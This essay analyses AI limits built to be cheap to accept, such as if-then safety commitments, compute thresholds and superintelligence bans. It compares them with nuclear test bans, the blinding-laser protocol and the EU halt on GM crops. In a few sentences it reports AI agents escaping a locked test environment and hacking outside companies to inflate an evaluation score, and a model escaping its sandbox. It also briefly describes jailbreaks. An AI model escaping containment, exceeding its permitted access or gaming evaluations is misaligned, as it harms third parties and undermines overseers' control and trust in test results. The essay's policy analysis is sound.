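# AI limits designed to be cheap to accept: conditional commitments, bans on unbuilt systems, thresholds and narrow rules

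## What makes a limit cheap, and what it can still buy

A limit on artificial intelligence is a rule or promise not to build, train, release or use some kind of AI system, or to do so only under stated conditions. Legislatures pass some limits, and companies adopt others voluntarily. Many limits offered since 2023 are designed so that the people who must obey them give up little at first. For example, a company promises extra protections only if its models turn out to be dangerous, a bill bans a machine that nobody has built, or a rule for large models covers only those larger than any that exist. People readily sign on to limits like these, and it is natural to suspect that they do so because the limits stop nothing.

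OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, drew that suspicion. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, ask AI developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers could loosen the limits as safety methods improve, but would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. Stephen Downes (2026), in a comment with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should sit, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

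States mostly keep the treaties they sign, and some scholars concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) respond in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that states can choose treaties that are easy to keep. They compare this to a school board that cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. A board member counts no more wrong notes at concerts than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Downs and colleagues propose measuring a treaty's difficulty by its "depth", the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They see nothing wrong with shallow treaties, but they argue that high compliance with a shallow treaty doesn't show that states would comply equally well with a deep one.

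Most AI limits that are easy to accept differ from a shallow treaty because, when they are signed, it is uncertain how much they will restrict anyone. A promise about dangerous models may change nothing for three years and then, in the fourth, stop a company from releasing its best product. The value of such a limit therefore depends on how likely it is to bind, meaning to stop something that someone would otherwise have done, and on what happens when it does.

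### Compute, frontier models and superintelligence

An AI model acquires its abilities in training, a long computation over large amounts of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in that computation, usually written as a power of ten, so 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times 10²⁵. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next.

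Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, but laws and proposals define it in different ways. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A system could meet the bill's definition while falling well short of the usual one.

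Some of this has already happened. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. It also reports that OpenAI disclosed that summer that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to raise their score on an evaluation.

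### Four ways to lower the cost

The cost of restraint is what a party expects to lose by accepting a limit, including the future options it gives up. Drafters can reduce this loss in four ways, each of which helps some people more than others.

The drafter can make a limit easier to accept by narrowing its scope. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons leaves a developer free to sell the same model for everything else, and ordinary users never notice. The burden falls on whoever wanted the forbidden use, such as a contractor whose whole business depends on it or a government that fears its rivals will go ahead while it holds back.

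The drafter can make the limit conditional, as in an if-then commitment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a typical case: *if* a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction, *then* its developer must add security measures, controls on release and real-time monitoring. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that until a model meets the condition, the developer pays only for designing and running the tests. The first company whose model meets it must then add the safeguards, which makes its customers wait for the new model and gives slower rivals time to catch up.

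A third method is to set the limit above current practice. A law may impose duties such as testing and reporting above a certain amount of training compute (a compute threshold), or ban training above that amount (a compute ceiling). Universities, small companies and nearly all users stay far below either limit. A few large developers will reach it if their models keep growing, and their home government will worry about foreign developers who don't follow such a limit.

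Finally, a legislature can ban AI systems that do not exist yet. No user loses a product and no company has to withdraw one, but investors may still lose money. Axios puts the share of the stock market tied to the AI boom at roughly 40 percent. Some of that value is presumably a bet on systems nobody has built, and to that extent a ban that investors found credible would cost shareholders money on the day it passed.

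Drafters often combine these methods. OpenAI's November proposal sets thresholds, makes development beyond them conditional on safeguards, and applies mainly to AI that has not been built yet.

### Cost and value in a simple model

The algebraic model below illustrates how making a limit easier to accept affects its usefulness. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the numbers are invented.

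Let *q* be the chance that the limit binds, *L* the loss to the party that accepts it when it does, *s* the chance that this party then obeys, and *h* the harm that obedience avoids. The expected cost of accepting is *qL*. The safety value, meaning the expected reduction in harm, is *qsh*. (A party that planned to cheat would count its cost as lower than *qL*, so the formula describes someone who signs in good faith.)

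Suppose a strict limit has a 50 percent chance of binding. If it binds, it would cost a company $100 billion, and there is an 80 percent chance that the company would obey it and so prevent $300 billion of harm. The company's expected cost is 0.5 × 100 = $50 billion, and the safety value is 0.5 × 0.8 × 300 = $120 billion. The limit is well worth having, but the company has enough influence to block it and will not accept an expected cost above $10 billion. So the drafters raise the threshold until the chance of binding is only 5 percent. This reduces the expected cost to $5 billion, which the company accepts, but it also reduces the safety value to $12 billion.

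The ratio of value to cost stays at *sh/L* because *q* appears in both and cancels. Lowering *q* therefore makes the limit easier to accept, but it reduces protection in the same proportion as cost, here by nine tenths. Critics who call such limits empty are right about the nine tenths that is lost. Supporters can answer that the strict version was never going to pass, and that a protection value of 12 is better than zero.

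A drafter can do better than this by changing something other than *q*, or by finding people who disagree about what *q* is.

| Version of the limit | *q* | *L* | *s* | *h* | Expected cost | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.5 | 100 | 0.8 | 300 | 50 | 120 |
| Rarely binds | 0.05 | 100 | 0.8 | 300 | 5 | 12 |
| Rarely binds, averts a far larger harm | 0.05 | 100 | 0.8 | 3,000 | 5 | 120 |
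| Strict, but a good substitute exists | 0.5 | 15 | 0.8 | 300 | 7.5 | 120 |
| Strict, as a sceptic sees it | 0.01 | 100 | 0.8 | 300 | 1 | 2.4 |

### Large harms and good substitutes

Even a limit that will probably never bind (a small *q*) is worth a good deal if the harm *h* is large enough compared with the loss *L*. Bans on superintelligence rest on this reasoning. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone set *h* so high that they favor a ban even if *q* is small. But *L* may be enormous as well. A machine that outperformed all humans at science would be very valuable if it were safe, and people who expect it to be safe will set *L* high and *h* close to zero.

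The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows that a limit can succeed when the harm it prevents is much larger than the loss it imposes. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes the treaty's success largely to American calculations of self-interest. The Environmental Protection Agency and the President's Council of Economic Advisers both concluded that ozone depletion would cause more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165, and the Council found that preventing them was worth far more than any estimate of the cost of controls, including industry's. By 2007 global emissions of the chemicals had fallen by more than 95 percent.

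It also shows that the same limit can be much easier for some countries to accept than for others. The United States had banned most aerosol uses of these chemicals, known as CFCs, in 1978, so the worldwide ban on CFCs in aerosols that its negotiators began to press for in 1983 would cost it almost nothing more. Britain earned foreign exchange by exporting CFCs, and its government, influenced by the producer Imperial Chemical Industries, led the public opposition.

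Substitutes also made a limit on CFCs easier to accept. American consumers had already cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half without much hardship, since there are other ways to apply deodorant. American industry began to change its position in 1986, apparently because it had made progress on safe replacements for CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, publicly supported an international freeze on emissions. In the model's terms, *L* had fallen sharply while *h* had not changed.

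It is unclear how deep the treaty was. Sunstein notes that many countries cut their CFC emissions before it took effect and by more than it required. Part of the reduction would therefore probably have happened without it. But the treaty covered chemicals already in wide use, so its cheapness did not depend on a low *q*. It was cheap, at least for the United States, because *L* was low.

The case for limits is harder to make for AI on both counts. A substitute helps only if it replaces the benefit without bringing back the danger. If a company barred from one training method finds another that yields the same model, it has lost nothing, but nobody is safer. The incentives also differ. Sunstein stresses that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had followed. AI developers describe their own position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might be safer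 if all slowed down but each loses by slowing alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 that, according to Axios, makes the same point. For such a company, *L* depends on who else has to obey the limit. A pause that would ruin one developer acting alone may be tolerable if five pause together, so a limit that covers rivals can be stricter than a promise made alone and still be easier to accept.

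### Disagreement about whether the limit will ever bind

So far everyone has shared the same estimate of *q*. In practice people differ widely about whether dangerous AI is coming, and this difference makes agreement easier. Two parties who cannot agree on what will happen can write what negotiators call a contingent contract, which sets out what each will do in either event. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen*, this lets them "live with" their differences.

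A legislator who thinks superintelligence is impossible might give a ban on it a 1 percent chance of ever binding. On the numbers above, voting for the ban has an expected cost of $1 billion, which that legislator can easily accept. A colleague who thinks the chance is 50 percent values the same ban at $120 billion. Both can support it without agreeing on how likely it is to bind. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, recommends conditional promises for this reason, as a compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities imminently and people who expect them very late or never. For the same reason, a sceptic could sign the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, whose text the Center for AI Safety reproduced in its newsletter.

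This works only where the people whose consent is needed are sceptics, and frontier developers are not. Altman and Brockman write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and a company that expects to build superintelligence will put *q* high and count *L* nearly in full. Disagreement about *q* can help a ban win votes in a legislature and signatures on a petition, but it does much less to win over the few companies the ban would stop.

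Not every sceptic will sign either, because someone who doubts the danger may still think the ban would bind immediately. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) makes this complaint about the Sanders–Casar bill, arguing that, on the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would outlaw. If that reading is right, *q* is close to 1 and the ban on an unbuilt machine is a ban on existing products. Loose definitions therefore make a ban harder to accept for the sceptics it was supposed to win over.

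### Cheap when made, costly when due

The model's most misleading simplification is treating *s*, the chance of obedience, as a fixed number. When a company signs a limit with a 5 percent chance of binding, it accepts an expected cost of $5 billion. If the condition is later met, *q* becomes 1 and the company faces the whole $100 billion. Even if it signed honestly and its aims haven't changed, it now has much more reason to break the promise.

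Economists call this time inconsistency, following Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The standard example is a floodplain. To discourage building there, a government announces that it won't pay for flood protection or relief. People build anyway because they correctly expect the government to help once thousands of families live by the river. The remedy is a rule that removes the later choice, such as a ban on building. As the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains, the government then has nobody to rescue because there are no houses on the floodplain.

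Anthropic's promise to pause has followed a similar course. Under the first version of its safety policy, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the pledge to pause was gone, and quoted an executive's objection to unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic (2026) said the revision drew on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. A serious argument for the change is that if a pause would only hand the lead to less careful rivals, then *h* has shrunk while *L* has grown, and keeping the promise might protect nobody. But AI companies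 were already known to be competing in 2023, so a promise that depended on rivals not pressing on was always likely to lapse.

Companies do sometimes restrict themselves even when it hurts them competitively. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Constantin quotes the company's November post, which describes a pause in September that came "at a real competitive cost". It is hard to tell how much a prior commitment contributed, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites both the hacking incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in the company's own safety framework.

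Punishment is one way to raise *s*, but it has to grow with the temptation to cheat. Downs and colleagues work this out for two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 percent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to stop both from cheating. As the agreed cut gets larger, each country gains more by cheating, so the retaliation must last longer. At about 37 percent, even permanent retaliation is barely enough, and no deeper cut can be sustained in their example. An AI limit adopted when *q* was low may carry only a sanction suited to a promise that cost little, perhaps some embarrassment in the press, and that will still be the only sanction when the limit starts to cost billions.

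*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to crush them, discusses two other mechanisms. Costly signals are steps that convey a party's intentions, or change its incentives, because they require a sacrifice. Foreclosure guarantees make the forbidden act difficult or impossible later. Both fit poorly with limits designed to be easy to accept. A liar can make a promise that requires no sacrifice as easily as an honest party can, so onlookers learn very little from it about who will keep it. Foreclosure guarantees require a party to give up something now, because they close off an option for good.

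The same reasoning is the best argument for acting early. Some solutions are available only while nobody knows who will hold power once AI matches or exceeds human abilities, a condition *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls a "veil of ignorance". Two evenly matched companies might both accept a rule that restrains whichever of them pulls ahead. Once one of them is ahead, it knows that it is the one the rule restrains. The leader will find the rule hard to escape if the parties have already set up inspectors and penalties, but it can abandon the rule if they only produced a statement.

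### What to ask of each limit

Applying the model to a real case requires knowing what the parties gave up, including options they might have wanted later, because that determines *L*. It also requires knowing what stayed allowed, because a permitted substitute can make a limit easy to accept but also useless if the substitute carries the same danger. Who decides whether the trigger is met matters too. A company that judges its own models can keep *q* at zero by never finding the danger, whereas an outside judge can make a limit bind against the company's wishes. Finally, the historical record may show whether the limit has ever bound and what it then stopped. Years of perfect compliance with a limit that never bound are weak evidence that the parties would comply if it did.

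## Earlier limits that were cheap to sign: nuclear tests, blinding lasers and GM crops

Governments accepted limits of this kind long before anyone proposed them for AI. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground but kept testing them underground. In 1995 a conference in Vienna banned blinding laser weapons, which hardly any army had. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved almost no new genetically modified (GM) crops but kept importing those it had already approved. All three limits largely held, and each left those it restrained with a close substitute for what they gave up. The limits may have held because they demanded so little of them.

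### The 1963 ban on tests above ground

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen device at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected the power of eight million tons of TNT and got almost twice that. Radioactive debris fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and both its crew and people living on an atoll in the area developed radiation sickness. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, an official history printed with the treaty's text, describes how alarm spread as people learned that fallout reached every region of the world. The UN General Assembly addressed the issue in a dozen resolutions.

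Talks on a nuclear test ban began in 1955 and soon got stuck on how to detect cheating. A bomb that explodes in the air scatters debris that other countries can detect, but from far away an underground explosion is hard to tell from an earthquake. In 1958 experts from eight countries designed a monitoring network with 170 to 180 stations on land and 10 on ships, and agreed that inspectors would still have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. American underground tests then showed that bombs were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Soviet Union would allow no more than three inspections a year on its territory. The United States eventually lowered its demand to seven, but the talks stalled.

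Meanwhile, the three powers stopped testing in November 1958 without a treaty or inspectors, relying only on public statements with various conditions attached. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound, but neither the United States nor Britain had resumed testing when the Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would test again. The Soviet Union tested two days later. (France, which had made no such promise, had by then tested four times.) The moratorium required each government to give up testing altogether, so it presumably became harder to keep with every year that weapons designers went without data.

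The negotiators broke the deadlock by leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree how to check a ban on them. According to a history published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, the Western powers had already offered a ban on tests everywhere except underground, with no inspections. In May 1963, 34 American senators proposed a resolution urging such a treaty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, had rejected the idea the year before, but on 2 July he called for it himself. The three governments then negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

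The treaty bans every nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in space or under water. It still allows underground explosions, as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's borders.

The treaty did much to solve the fallout problem. According to the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, the average yearly dose from test fallout peaked at about 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and had dropped to about 0.005 by the end of the century. Some of that drop came from radioactive decay, which could lower the dose only because the largest testers had stopped adding to it.

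Weapons development continued after the treaty. The United States conducted about 350 tests up to the end of 1963 and about 680 afterwards, while the Soviet Union conducted about 220 and 490 in the same periods. The Nuclear Museum quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who judges that the treaty "did little to limit the superpower nuclear arms race" but helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. It also quotes the State Department conceding that the treaty had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons.

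The Partial Test Ban Treaty still allowed underground tests, which gave weapons designers most of the data they wanted without the fallout. The treaty therefore made people much safer from fallout while requiring its signatories to give up little. It did very little to limit the arms race, because the danger there came from better bombs, and those tested underground were just as dangerous. The treaty was harder to accept for France and China, whose weapons programs were younger. They refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

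### The 150-kiloton limit

The parties to the 1963 treaty declared that they sought an end to all tests, including underground ones. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union next agreed not to test any weapon with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The cap took effect at the end of March 1976, so both countries had more than a year and a half to finish any larger tests they had planned.

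The treaty contains no explanation for the number, which seems most likely to have been a compromise between the weapons laboratories and the supporters of a full ban. A lower cap would have cut further into the tests that the laboratories still wanted. The limits of detection do not account for the number, because seismometers could pick up far smaller explosions.

The cap did rule out the largest tests. The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* notes that both countries had carried out many tests above 150 kilotons in the 1960s and could no longer test weapons of a megaton or more. But they could keep the large warheads they had already tested and go on testing smaller ones. According to a summary by PNND, a network of parliamentarians, the treaty also obliged them to hold the number of underground tests "to a minimum", but the clause didn't specify a number.

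A cap also turned out to be harder to check than a ban. Rivals can show that a country broke a complete ban by detecting an explosion, but to show that it broke a cap they must also measure the explosion's size, and from another continent a test of 160 kilotons looks much like one of 140. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a critique from the early 1980s, notes that any finding of a Soviet violation rested on interpreting signals received thousands of miles away. Even the designers could not predict a yield exactly, so the two sides agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*.

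These doubts explain much of the 16-year gap between signature and ratification. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty did not go to the Senate until July 1976 because the White House was waiting for a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. The Reagan administration later refused to ratify it without better verification, and talks on verification began only in November 1987. The following year, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the success of these experiments with the ratification in December 1990. The Senate vote was 98 to 0.

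Ratification changed little about what the two countries tested, because each had announced in 1976 that it would observe the cap in the meantime. Governments can keep a promise for 14 years without being legally bound by it, at least when doing so causes them little inconvenience.

### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and mark targets. By the 1980s some were also developing lasers to knock out an enemy's sights and sensors, and such a beam can burn the retina of whoever is looking. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal, but the conference declined. The Red Cross lawyer Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, an account of the negotiations, that a few interested states objected and the great majority thought such weapons were science fiction. That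 majority saw no reason to discuss a ban, even though it would not have required them to give anything up.

They changed their minds when the weapons came onto the market. In the spring of 1995 Norinco, a Chinese arms company, exhibited a portable laser with a leaflet that listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers among its main uses. The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a rifle-mounted device that could blind people permanently at up to a kilometer. Human Rights Watch (1995) described ten American programs for laser weapons, all of which could apparently blind people, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in support of a ban. The United States had been the only country to oppose a ban at the preparatory talks in January, but on 1 September, three weeks before the Vienna conference, it announced that it would support one.

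After changing its position, the United States supplied much of the wording of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). The protocol forbids countries to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness "to unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. The ban covers a weapon even if blinding is only one of its combat functions. The Red Cross won this point against the French delegation, which had understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively".

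Almost everything else that armies did with lasers stayed legal. They may still use them to find ranges and guide weapons, even if the beam sometimes blinds someone by accident. They may also use dazzlers, which blind people temporarily, and attack optical equipment. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, reads this last exemption as a loophole that leaves only the naked eye protected. Doswald-Beck replies that the exemption cannot cover a beam aimed at someone using binoculars, because the beam blinds the person and does nothing to the binoculars. Armies may even use a laser to kill, and Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, calls the resulting distinction "morally bizarre".

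Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four objected that this would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate, so the protocol has no production ban and no inspectors. It defines blindness as eyesight worse than 20/200 on the standard chart. A specialist in laser injuries had advised against this because the chart measures blur, whereas a laser destroys part of the retina, but a few delegations insisted on a figure, including one that said its weapons designers needed it.

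The Pentagon canceled LCMS in October 1995, about a month after the Army awarded the first production contract. Arkin puts the program's expected value at $250 million, and The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reported that the Army had already spent $23 million. The new policy therefore stopped a weapons program almost at once, nearly three years before the protocol came into force. Still, the Army was not losing much. A Pentagon spokesman said the department's civilian leaders had found little real value in LCMS, and that its backpack was so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else. Norinco seems to have taken its own laser off the market.

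Human Rights Watch (1998) reported that the Pentagon had canceled several blinding lasers since 1995 but appeared to be modifying others, such as the Saber 203, for use as dazzlers. The distinction is hard to enforce because, as Doswald-Beck points out, any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one.

Crootof considers this by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon. By 2015 no party had violated it and no state had used a permanently blinding laser in war. There may have been at least one earlier victim. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) relates the Red Cross's account of an American soldier blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker in 1991. It is hard to say how many people the ban has saved. The Red Cross expected these weapons to spread widely because they were small and portable, and if they would have done so without the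 ban, the number could be large. But if other armies had come to share the Pentagon's low opinion of LCMS, few would have bought such a weapon anyway.

### The European halt on GM crops

The European Union stopped approving new GM crops without passing a law against them. According to a chronology by the campaign group GMWatch (2004), the last approvals of living GM plants came in October 1998, for two carnations. By then the EU had cleared 18 GM varieties. In June 1999 France and Greece led a group of governments in calling for a moratorium. They made it conditional, saying they would block approvals only until the EU had stricter rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the food chain.

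*Agricultural Biotechnology*, a briefing for the US Congress (Becker and Hanrahan, 2004), links European wariness of GM crops to several food scares. British authorities had insisted that people could not catch mad cow disease from beef, but by 1996 the evidence suggested that they could. In 1999 inspectors found dioxin in Belgian meat and eggs. GM crops had caused neither problem, but they came up for approval when few Europeans trusted the regulators.

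American corn growers bore the most visible cost. Their sales to the EU fell from about $300 million a year to less than a tenth of that after the halt. American grain handlers mixed GM corn that the EU had approved with GM corn that it had not, so exporters could not promise that any shipload was free of unapproved varieties. The loss was painful for those exporters but small for the industry, since Europe had been buying only about 4 percent of American corn exports. The halt did not cause all of the loss. Reuters (1999) reported that European importers were avoiding American corn and soybeans because their customers were worried about GM food.

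Europeans gave up much less. They grew most of their own corn, their farmers could go on planting conventional seed, and shoppers could buy the same foods as before. Losing American soybeans might have been harder, because Europe depended on imported soy and the United States was a major supplier, with GM varieties on 81 percent of its soybean land by 2003. But the EU had approved the American GM soybean before the halt began, and the halt did not affect existing approvals. The governments had stopped the crops they could easily do without. Some European farmers did want the new varieties, according to American officials, and seed companies had 22 products waiting for approval by January 2004, but the worried public had more votes than either group.

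The EU adopted its stricter rules in July 2003. Food and animal feed made from GM crops now needed a label even if no trace of the modification remained, unless the GM content was accidental and no more than 0.9 percent. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that had eaten GM feed did not need a label, a concession to livestock farmers who relied on imported soy. The EU ended its halt on approvals in 2004 by approving a GM sweet corn.

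Little GM farming followed in Europe. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology reported that in June 2005 a large majority of EU governments refused to lift several national bans on approved products. The Corn Refiners Association (2023) lists one variety of corn, Monsanto's MON 810, as the only GM crop grown in the EU, although the European Commission had approved further GM crops for import in 2022. Europe still imports GM crops and grows almost none, roughly as it did during the halt.

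It is doubtful whether the halt made anyone safer. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged it at the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay. The national bans covered products that the EU's own regulators had judged safe, and the panel found that none of the bans rested on a proper risk assessment, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, argue that at least some of the bans followed a careful re-examination of the science. If the regulators were right, though, the harm avoided (*h* in the model above) was close to zero, and so was the safety value, however well the limit held. EU officials defended their caution as necessary to win consumers' trust.

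### Low cost and the rival explanations

Public pressure helped to produce all three limits, and without it governments might have adopted none of them, even though they had little to give up. The blinding laser ban shows this best. Governments could have accepted it at least as easily in 1986, when nobody had a production contract to cancel, but they ignored it until campaigners had organized and a company had put the weapon on sale. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, give much of the credit to the way the Red Cross argued its case. It held four meetings of experts to gather medical and legal evidence, and it focused on blindness, an injury that anyone can imagine.

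Campaigners got governments to negotiate over nuclear tests and blinding lasers, but their pressure does less to explain which limits governments accepted. The governments with the most to lose decided how much they would give up. People had been alarmed about fallout since 1954, but the test ban treaty came only in 1963, within weeks of Khrushchev agreeing to leave out underground tests. At the Vienna talks on lasers, most states would have accepted a general rule against using lasers to blind people in war, but the United States and Britain wanted a narrower ban on weapons designed for that purpose, and they got it.

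Landmines are a useful comparison because armies had them in large numbers and thought them indispensable. Rosert and Sauer describe how a coalition of more than a thousand organizations won a treaty against antipersonnel mines in 1997. China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations, and the United States took part but tried to weaken the text. So campaigners can win a limit on a weapon that armies value, but some of the countries that would have to give up the most may stay out. The campaigners also publicized studies finding that mines had a negligible effect on the outcome of wars, to persuade generals that they would not be giving up much.

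A weapon's military usefulness largely determines how much a state loses by giving it up, so usefulness is not really a rival explanation. Crootof combines her own historical study with one by Sean Watts and finds that bans tend to work when the weapon is ineffective, when armies have other means to the same end, and when they have not yet adopted it. Blinding lasers fit this description well, since a dazzler can often do the same job. Crootof drew up the list to warn against treating the laser ban as a model for autonomous weapons, which can do things no other weapon can. The warning applies even more strongly to superintelligence, because the companies trying to build it value it far more than the Pentagon ever valued LCMS.

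Ease of verification clearly mattered in 1963, when the parties banned tests in exactly the places where both sides trusted their own instruments. It cannot explain why governments accepted the laser protocol, which has no inspectors, or why two hostile governments kept to a 150-kiloton cap on tests for 14 years while arguing about how to measure them. The difference probably lies in what a country could gain by cheating. Secret underground tests could have given the Soviet Union better warheads than the United States had, so the United States would not give up its own tests on trust. A secret stock of blinding lasers would have given a country very little advantage, so governments could do without inspectors. If that is right, a limit that requires countries to give up little can also survive on weaker checks, but only for as long as they have little use for what it forbids.

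## If-then commitments in AI companies' safety policies

The ban on blinding lasers lasted without inspectors because armies had little use for the weapon. AI companies also had no inspectors when they began limiting themselves in 2023, but they were promising to hold back their own best product. They made these promises as if-then commitments, which require little of a company while its models are weak. By 2026, models had come close enough to several of the conditions to show how far the companies would keep their promises.

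### How the commitment works

Holden Karnofsky developed the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in January 2025, so he is not a neutral party. As Karnofsky describes it, a company first names a capability that would make a model dangerous, which he calls a tripwire. It picks tests that can show whether a model has that capability or is getting close, and decides which protections such a model would need. It then promises to hold back release, or to stop further training, while those protections are missing.

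Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments avoid slowing AI development needlessly because the expensive steps apply only to models that pose the risk. A developer that expects to reach the tripwire can start work on the protections early, and if they are ready in time, there is no delay.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Few people know how to make one that could kill on a large scale, and very few of those want to. A model that could coach anyone through the work would remove the need for that expertise. Karnofsky imagines a malicious user with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that user a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of making and releasing such a weapon.

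The developer of such a model may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. This is hard because users can often "jailbreak" a model by finding wording that gets it to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. The developer must also make it highly unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has them can remove the refusals.

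The ideal test of whether a model has reached the tripwire would be to have ordinary people try to build the weapon with the model's help, then compare their success with that of a group using only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run that experiment. Novices could instead attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive, so developers usually start with written questions on biology and chemistry. A model that answers them worse than a person working without AI is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, and its developer can carry on. If the model does well, the developer needs a harder test. Karnofsky also suggests a buffer, so that the protections take effect when a model seems close to the tripwire.

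If a model gets that close and the red team (people whose job is to break the safeguards) can still get weapons advice out of it, the company cannot release it. If the model's weights are also poorly guarded, the company should not even store it, which in practice means stopping training before the model gets that far. The same promise is much stricter for a developer that publishes its weights. No known safeguard keeps working once the weights are public, so that developer can comply only by withholding them.

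### Six candidate triggers

Companies published their early tripwires with little explanation of how they had chosen them. To start that discussion, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six:

- advising a nonexpert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state program to deploy far more damaging chemical or biological weapons
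- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective, for example in votes changed per dollar
- dramatically strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities
- automating research and development on AI itself, or dramatically accelerating it

He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The damage had to be likely even after society reacted. Fraud might fail this test, because banks would invest in better detection after the first incidents. He also left out dangers that a company could remove quickly and cheaply, since it could remove them without waiting for a trigger.

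Karnofsky pairs the tripwires with what he calls limit evals, the hardest tests anyone could practically run within a year or so. For the weapons tripwire, this might mean having the model guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes, no remaining practical test could show that it is safe, and the company should act as though the danger is real.

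### From one policy to many

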